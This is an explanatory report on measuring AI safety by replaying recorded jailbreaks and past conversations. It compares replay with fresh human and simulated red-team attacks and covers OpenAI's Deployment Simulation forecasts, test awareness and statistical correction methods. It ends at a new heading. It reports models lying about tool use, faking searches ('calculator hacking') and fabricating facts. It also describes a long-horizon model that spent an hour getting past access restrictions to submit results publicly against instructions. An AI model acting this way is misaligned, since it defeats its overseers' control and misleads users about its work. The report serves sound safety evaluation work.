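A developer may train a new model to refuse the same attacks that an evaluator later replays on it. This can happen by accident, when a published set ends up in the training data, or on purpose, when the developer wants to fix known failures. Either way, the replay score falls, but the model may be no better at resisting new attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of known attacks did not protect models from adaptive ones.

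*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that might come from such training. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both as written and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Across all eight models, the disguises raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

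A model that has learned to recognise the form of a well-known jailbreak might refuse it whatever it asks for. It would look robust in a replay of famous attacks but could still fail on an unfamiliar one, or even on the plain request. Maple and colleagues mention this explanation alongside others, including real robustness, errors by the judge, and models that didn't understand the disguised text. Their results don't show which is right. They keep their attack prompts private, partly so that developers can't train on them.

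The other recent evidence comes from guardrail models, separate classifiers that screen messages to and from a chat model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a public detector that scored a perfect 1.0 on a test set overlapping with public data and 0 on an unseen set. The score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

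*GuardNet* attributes that collapse to memorisation, but the unseen set, JBB-Behaviors, consists of plainly worded requests, which a detector designed to spot injected instructions might miss even if it had memorised nothing. Results on classifiers also can't show how much contamination lowers replay scores for chat models, and there are few direct measurements of that effect.

An evaluator could estimate the effect with two sets of attacks, one published and one private, collected in the same way. Suppose both succeed 40% of the time on a model trained before the published set came out. On a newer model, the published set succeeds 5% of the time and the private set 25%. The 15-point fall on the private set would be the better estimate of how much the newer model had improved against attacks of that kind. The additional 20-point fall on the published set would suggest that the developer had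 trained on those attacks or on close copies.

### What a fixed set does better

Fixed attacks are still useful, and some of the researchers who find their limits also defend them. Zhang and colleagues call static replay valuable for tracking known risks and suggest turning new failures into regression tests. The case for replay is that its results are comparable, it costs little, and it gives a clear answer to one narrow question.

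Because every model receives the same attacks, small differences are easier to detect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed on an old model and 170 on a new one. If the two models had faced separate random sets of 1,000, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If they instead faced the same set, and 40 attacks worked only on the old model while 10 worked only on the new one, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

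Results from live attacks vary much more between runs. If they varied as much as Mitra's did on Gemma 2, an evaluator would need about 100 runs on each model to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.5 points. Each run also requires many queries to the target, whereas a replay needs one reply per attack message. Franco abandoned one of the adaptive attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

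A fixed set of prompts can also show that a newer model is worse than its predecessor. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used 726 prompts written by 26 professional red teamers, half of them with images. Four models and, later, their successors received these prompts, and people rated how harmful the replies were. Overall attack success rates rose by 8% for OpenAI's models and 10% for Anthropic's, and fell by 7% for Mistral's and 5% for Alibaba's. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also refused far fewer prompts outright.

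Different groups rated the two generations, so differences between the raters could explain part of each change. But a stricter second group alone wouldn't explain why two families got worse while the other two improved. Mitra's study has a similar result. Gemma 3 was also the weakest generation on a set of 400 prompts that hadn't been evolved, with an attack success rate of 11.3%, although the archives evolved on other generations barely showed this weakness. A fixed set may therefore reveal a new weakness better if nobody has tuned it to an older model.

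A rise in the success rate of a fixed set of attacks is generally stronger evidence of a change in safety than a fall is. The rate can fall without the model becoming safer if the model was trained on the attacks, if the attacks are poorly matched to it, or through regression to the mean. If the rate rises and the judge and settings haven't changed, the new model probably does fail more often on those attacks.

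As a regression test, replay shows directly whether a known failure has come back, but it may take repeated runs. If an attack now works one time in ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

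## Can replay forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use?

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so developers also want to know how often a new model will lie about its work or write something abusive in everyday conversations. Last-reply replay suits this question better than it suits attacks. The main evidence comes from Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues use at OpenAI to forecast misbehaviour before a release. After the release, they check the forecasts against real conversations, which outside researchers can't do. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the real rate for 15 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but overall no better than assuming that the rates wouldn't change.

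### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
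4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for an automated grader, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Unlike the transcripts in a red-team archive, these conversations are a random sample of the old traffic, not chosen for how they ended. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes them comparable, but it can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both, a forecast that exactly matches the measured rate will still be half the true rate.

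Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. People with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats.

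The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked only the last reply in each conversation. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonest behaviour, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most of these nine are slightly refined versions of categories from *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 post by three members of the same team.

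### Three versions of one forecast

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The "no change" forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI tests each new model on these conversations and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models.

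OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. Because OpenAI picked prompts that had produced failures before, a new model's scores can also improve through regression to the mean. To turn the scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category relating the three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts to their failure rates in real use, both on a logarithmic scale.

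The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, publicly filing their forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the outcome. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so these forecasts were blind but not made entirely in advance.

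After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the comparison forecasts, both of which favoured the simulation. A programming error had weakened the forecast from Challenging Prompts. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. The table gives the *p*-value for each version, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the comparison forecast.

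| Version | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-value for the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues say the comparison should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

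The tests score each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. With a forecast rate *p* and an observed rate *r*, the score is

−[*r* × log *p* + (1 − *r*) × log(1 − *p*)],

where lower is better. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect the average much more than rare ones, and three of them nearly decided the comparison with "no change". The simulation won clearly on lying about tools, lost by about the same amount on fabricated facts, and lost by a little over half as much on calculator hacking. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search.

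Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average score. Correcting a copying mistake in that category also accounts for nearly all of the change in the average between the last two versions. So the *p*-value of 0.66 doesn't support the claim that simulation beats "no change", but a test that depends on so few categories could easily have missed a real advantage.

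### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A developer may care most about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases across three launches, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The comparison covers only disallowed content because Challenging Prompts has no tests for the other behaviours. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

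Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so the scores were tied, which the researchers counted as misses. In the ten cases without a tie, Challenging Prompts was right seven times and the simulation nine. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, neither much better than chance.

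Predicting which of two models will misbehave more often is easier than predicting either model's rate, because an error that affects both simulated rates equally doesn't change which is higher. For example, the simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 56.0. If it underestimated the other model's rate by the same proportion, it would still rank the two models correctly, even though its forecast for GPT-5.2 was about a third too low.

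The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
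| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, when in fact it more than tripled.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across the launches was a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of category and launch. Most of that correlation comes from some behaviours being a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88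 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The simulation did better than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 others. But a no-change forecast is bound to be off by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much. The developer could still use the simulation to flag large changes, and keep last year's rate as the estimate when the simulation predicts only a small change.

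The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's real rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. Part of this lead comes from the awkward conversion of prompt scores into real rates, which uses lines fitted to only three earlier models each. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which converts to a predicted rate of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

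The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers checked after the release and found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it beforehand, though the behaviour was fairly common. With GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new, so that release didn't test whether the simulated audit could catch a new behaviour.

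### How much of the error came from old conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one (environment error). It can also be wrong because conversations with the old model differ from those people will have with the new one (prefix error). The prefix is the part of each conversation that the replay keeps. Prefix error includes the influence of the old model's replies and any change in what people ask.

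To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it rewrite replies in its own conversations. This gives three rates for each category: the original forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations (*F*), the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations (*O*), and the real rate (*R*). Then

*F* ÷ *R* = (*F* ÷ *O*) × (*O* ÷ *R*).

The first ratio on the right is the prefix error, because its two rates use the same model and simulated product and differ only in the conversations. The second is the environment error, because its two rates use the same model and source of conversations and differ only in the setting. The two errors can partly cancel.

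Most of the largest errors came from imperfect simulation of the product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, and tools are hard to simulate. When OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5, it still found differences between real and simulated rates for GPT-5.4 and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates.

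This is encouraging for last-reply replay of ordinary conversations, because engineers can fix software, whereas they have no way to collect conversations with a model that nobody has used. Still, a factor of 2.5 is the difference between 20 cases and 50, and the result comes from one pair of closely related models in the same product.

Using more recent conversations may reduce prefix error further. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than between successive models. OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during those weeks, so shifts in what users asked may explain only part of the variation.

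### Why the result doesn't carry over to attackers

Old conversations work well here because ordinary users behave much the same with either model. Suppose the old model refuses 2% of opening requests and the new one refuses 3%, and that the new model misbehaves in its next reply 30 times per 100,000 after an answer and 60 times per 100,000 after a refusal. Last-reply replay would forecast 30.6 cases per 100,000, and the real rate would be 30.9. In the two-turn attack example, where the two models reacted to the opening very differently, it was off by 12 percentage points.

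If GPT-5.4 has a weakness that GPT-5.2 lacked, few conversations with GPT-5.2 will expose it when replayed, and ordinary users of GPT-5.4 will seldom encounter it either. The forecast for ordinary use can therefore be accurate even if an attacker can easily make the model misbehave.

A forecast can also be close to the true total while being far off on the attack success rate. Suppose that ordinary users produce 60 cases of harmful content per 100,000 conversations, and that another 10 in every 100,000 conversations are attacks. If old attacks succeed 10% of the time in replay but live attackers succeed 40% of the time, the forecast total is 61 and the real total is 64. The forecast is within 5% of the real total, but it understates the attack success rate by a factor of four.

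In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is consistent with ordinary users rarely changing what they say next because of differences between two similar models. It is not evidence that simulating a single turn is enough for users who deliberately adapt to a model's replies.

OpenAI says the method complements red-teaming but does not replace it. It tests GPT-5.5's resistance to jailbreaks separately, using multi-turn attacks that can adapt and escalate, and reports how well the model resists them in the worst case. For subjects such as self-harm, it uses simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and grades every reply in the conversation. In its later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still reports results on difficult requests from real traffic and from human red-teaming.

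### Does the replay look like a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the researchers measured how often that might happen. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test or real use. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any thoughts about being monitored or graded. Williams and colleagues report these rates for GPT-5.2:

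| Sign of awareness | Simulation | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls it a test | 5.12% | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.007% | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers monitoring or grading | 0.076% | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

Traditional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. The simulation produced slightly fewer signs of test awareness than real use did. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that the difference arises because broken tools and other surprises trigger such signs.

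These figures are less reassuring for replayed attacks. GPT-5.2 was rewriting replies in its own old conversations, so the comparison shows that the simulated setting seems natural, but not whether another model's replies would stand out. The conversations were also ordinary. Many of the real ones that the detector mistook for tests came from people casually trying out what the model could do. Red-team transcripts resemble those conversations much more than everyday requests do, so a model would probably recognise them as tests more often.

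Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests of agents and in similar real situations, where the agent met a warning or restriction during a long task. All six behaved safely less often in the tests than in the real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misstating the test's purpose made them substantially worse. A test can therefore overstate risk if the model misunderstands what the test is for, and counting how often models notice a test doesn't measure that error.

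### Replay when the model uses tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent acts on files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Rebuilding all of them is often impractical, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools by writing plausible results for each action.

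They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of outside services. A third model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

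When GPT-5.4 reran its own tasks this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The researchers don't report comparing their forecasts for GPT-5.5 with its behaviour in later use. The aids also help least when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is when a forecast matters most, because the original run shows what the tools returned to the old model.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison before releasing GPT-5.5, in which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continued the same partly finished tasks. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, such as treating existing work as its own and making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the problems were minor. Problems at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

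### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

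This is a good result, given that the conversations were two to three years old and contained replies from much weaker models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the same test on five models and found that replaying WildChat conversations brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate. None of the old conversations could have contained that behaviour, so a replay can reveal a new behaviour as long as the situations that trigger it are in the data. However, the errors varied widely, and a range covering 95% of the forecasts would have to allow for errors of up to a factor of about 11 in either direction.

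A model's private reasoning helps a grader decide whether a false statement was a lie, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without that reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories in this larger test rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty.

Forecasts from the public data were least accurate for agent-related behaviour. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such short conversations give a model few chances to misreport the results of a long task.

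Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat messages to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. The ranking was almost identical to the one from Petri, an automated tool that probes for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, for the 11 models with published Petri results. The researchers don't know whether this is because everyday failures predict dangerous ones or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday failures, such as excessive compliance or overconfidence. Until someone finds out, the agreement is weak evidence that ordinary chats can reveal how a model behaves under pressure.

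### What old conversations can't contain

Replay is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that answered a billion messages a day could therefore have nearly 5,000 failures of one kind every day, and the method couldn't usefully estimate their rate.

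The limit for discovering an unknown kind of failure is higher. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000, because a failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten. The calculation depends on that assumption, which nobody has shown to be true.

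A larger sample or a better choice of conversations can help with rare failures, but not with failures triggered by situations that have never occurred. Such situations can arise when a new model has abilities the old one lacked, or when people start using it for new kinds of work. This is the coverage problem from off-policy evaluation, and reweighting the old conversations can't solve it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and employees began using it under monitoring. In one task, they told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's published instructions were to submit results to a public website, so the model spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access and submitted its work there. Earlier models had given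 up when they met the same restrictions.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour and others like it. The company doesn't name those tests, so the case isn't a direct trial of Deployment Simulation, but it shows what a replay of old tasks would lack. If an earlier model gave up on a task, the record ends there and doesn't show what a more persistent model would try after an hour of failed attempts.

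Grading a single reply would also have missed part of the problem, because in some incidents each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. The situations came from the new model's own failures, so they were at least ones that it does reach. But OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, because of randomness and because the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the safeguards catch misbehaviour.

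## How can replay be combined with fresh attacks?

OpenAI could measure how far off its forecasts were only once people were using the new model. An evaluator studying attacks doesn't have to wait, because red teamers can attack the new model before its release. Attacking it live in every stored scenario would cost too much, but live attacks in a random sample of scenarios are enough to estimate replay's average error and correct for it.

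### Correcting the replay average

A scenario here means a harmful goal and its setting, together with a recorded attack. The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the archive and split them at random into a small group and a large one.
2. Replay the recorded attacks from both groups on the target model.
3. Have red teamers attack the target live in every scenario of the small group, under a fixed time limit.
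4. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and calculate

corrected rate = replay rate in the large group + average of (live outcome − replay outcome) in the small group.

Because the split is random, the replay rate is the same in both groups on average, so the two replay terms cancel and leave the live success rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if replay is badly wrong, for whatever reason. But the small group has to be random, because if the red team picks the scenarios it finds most promising, the measured difference applies only to those.

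Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who can obtain only a few measurements but many machine-learning predictions. Here the live attack is the measurement and the replay is the prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, for a simple average, the formula is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. The formula also has the same form as doubly robust estimation, except that a random draw replaces the importance weights, so it doesn't require the probabilities of the models' replies. *PERRY* (2025) adapts the idea to off-policy evaluation with auxiliary data.

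With *n* scenarios in the small group and *N* in the large one, the standard error is

√[variance of (live − replay) ÷ *n* + variance of replay ÷ *N*].

### A worked example

Suppose the small group has 200 scenarios and the large one has 2,000. Suppose also that replay succeeds in 8% of scenarios and live attacks in 22%, and that every replay success is also a live success. Live attacks then succeed where replay fails in 14% of scenarios, and adding this to the replay rate gives a corrected rate of 8% + 14% = 22%.

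An estimate from the live attacks alone would have a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 200), or about 2.9 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 2,000), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval shrinks from about 16–28% to 17–27%. Replay alone on all 2,200 scenarios would have a standard error of 0.6 points, but its estimate would be 14 points too low.

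The 2,000 additional replays improve the estimate about as much as 69 more live attacks would. They don't help more because replay fails in 92% of scenarios, and live attackers still succeed in about 15% of those, but the replay results don't show which ones. These successes make up nearly two-thirds of all live successes, and only live attacks can measure how common they are. Even a million replays would leave the standard error at about 2.5 points.

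If replay had instead succeeded in 20% of scenarios, again only in those where the live attack also succeeded, the standard error would have been 1.3 points. Replay most reduces the number of live attacks needed when its results closely follow the live ones, so an archive of obsolete attacks reduces that number by almost nothing.

A poor replay can make the estimate less precise. If replay succeeded in half the scenarios and its results were unrelated to the live ones, the standard error would rise to 4.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the replay outcomes in both parts of the formula by a weight chosen from the data. When replay is uninformative, the weight is near 0 and the estimate is close to the plain live average. In the main example, the best weight is about 0.77, and using it hardly changes the standard error.

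*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for how many hard-to-obtain measurements a study needs when it also has predictions. In the example, reaching a standard error of 2 points would take 429 scenarios with live attacks alone and 332 with the corrected design. At half an hour per attack, running 97 fewer attacks would save a red teamer about 48 hours.

Evaluators have to measure the correction again for every new model, because the 14-point difference depends on how the target responds to old messages, and the next model may respond differently. The result also depends on the red teamers, their time limit and the archive's mix of goals. If the red teamers learn from one scenario to the next, the 200 results are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula estimates.

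### Replacing the script with a simulated attacker

Recorded messages fail partly because they respond to replies that the target never wrote. A simulated attacker avoids this by responding to the target's actual replies. It is a language model that has been trained on red-team transcripts or simply told to attack. It costs far less than a human red team, so an evaluator can run it in every scenario. But its success rate can stand in for that of human attackers only if it behaves like them.

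Most of the evidence on how closely simulators resemble people comes from simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators bringing the same 165 airline and shop requests to one customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative. They gave all their details at once and seldom complained, and the GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. A simulated attacker with the same habits would probably accept refusals too easily and make the target look safer than it is.

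In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate on shop requests from 67% to 76%. They also compared simulated and real customers in the United States on 18 tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded with real customers 39% of the time. On tasks where it had failed in all five, it succeeded with real customers 31% of the time. The researchers sorted the tasks by those same five runs, so regression to the mean could explain part of the gap on the tasks that always failed in simulation, but it is less likely to explain the gap on the tasks that succeeded three times.

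The simulated results also matched speakers of Standard American English (average error of 11.7 points) better than speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points). A simulated attacker might likewise resemble some red teamers much more than others.

One possible remedy is to train simulators on real users' messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* and found that GPT-4o's score on simulated coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They also report that better assistants make worse simulators. But a simulator that is harder to deal with is not necessarily more lifelike. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained this way, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' 100-point scale of resemblance to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. *SimulatorArena* (2025),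 however, concludes that simulators given profiles of individual users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people.

A simulated attacker, unlike a simulated customer, can be useful without resembling a real person. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red by rewarding it for successful attacks while the models it attacked learned to resist. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection. It succeeded in far more scenarios than the human participants had. They caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise notes that automated methods don't naturally produce some human strategies, such as splitting a harmful request into pieces.

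The success rate of an attacker trained to win is a better lower bound on what the best attacker could do. It doesn't show how often the original red team would have succeeded, because the trained attacker may be much stronger than that team or miss different weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 with both replayed and fresh attacks. None of the competition's human-written attacks worked when replayed, and the one apparent success was a grading mistake. GPT-Red's fresh attacks in the same kind of scenario succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. Replay could not have helped estimate that rate, because every replayed attack failed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often, but the test also left out the additional defences that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

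A target can look robust only because the simulated attacker is weak. For *ADVERSA* (2026), Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to attack, after finding that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The trained attacker still refused three times in 15 conversations, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each refusal used up one of Gemini's ten rounds. During development it also drifted from its goal in long conversations, probably because its training examples were single messages. Three of its four successes came on the first message, so this small pilot provides little evidence about its ability to adapt.

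### Checking the simulation against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend running simulators on many tasks and having people repeat a smaller set of them. The corrected estimator works for this design if the simulated attacker's result replaces the replay result.

A simulator with the right overall success rate may still add little precision. Suppose simulated and human attackers each succeed in 22% of scenarios, but both succeed in only 15% of scenarios. With the group sizes from the worked example, the standard error is 2.8 points, barely better than using the human attacks alone. Choosing the best weight for the simulated results reduces it to 2.4 points. The correction benefits from agreement on individual scenarios, which a comparison of average success rates doesn't measure.

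The evaluator must also keep the 200 human attacks out of the simulator's training data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a predictor and to correct it makes the errors look smaller than they are and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Trying several simulators on the 200 scenarios and keeping the one that matches best causes a milder form of the same problem.

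### Finding failures that are too rare to sample

If no live attack succeeds in 200 random scenarios, the evaluator can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 1.5%. For rarer failures, it is more efficient to test risky inputs more often than they occur and then give them less weight in the estimate.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 stored conversations as risky. The target model fails on 10% of the flagged conversations and 0.01% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.11%. A uniform sample of 1,000 would contain about one failure. The evaluator instead tests 500 from each group and calculates

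estimated rate = 1% × rate among flagged + 99% × rate among others.

This sample contains about 50 failures, and the standard error falls from about 0.10 to 0.05 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Usually none of its 500 conversations fails, and the estimate is about 0.10%. But about one time in 20, one fails. That failure counts for 198 conversations and raises the estimate to 0.30%.

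Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in models with only one to four layers. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, came from running each model on about four billion inputs. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs. They compared four:

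- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target token's score, treating each position separately, and then reweights the results.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one input token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's activations on each ordinary input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns *n* real samples into *n*² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token.
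- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close.

The two importance-sampling methods were the most accurate. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next and, unlike importance sampling, does not have to find an input that triggers the event. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

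*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticises how that comparison handled failed searches. Importance sampling estimates a probability of zero when it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu also found that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent. They argue that this can be an advantage when missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

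Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if someone can calculate the probability ratios, but nobody can calculate them for human red teamers. The paper's experiments are also much simpler than conversations, because they cover only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

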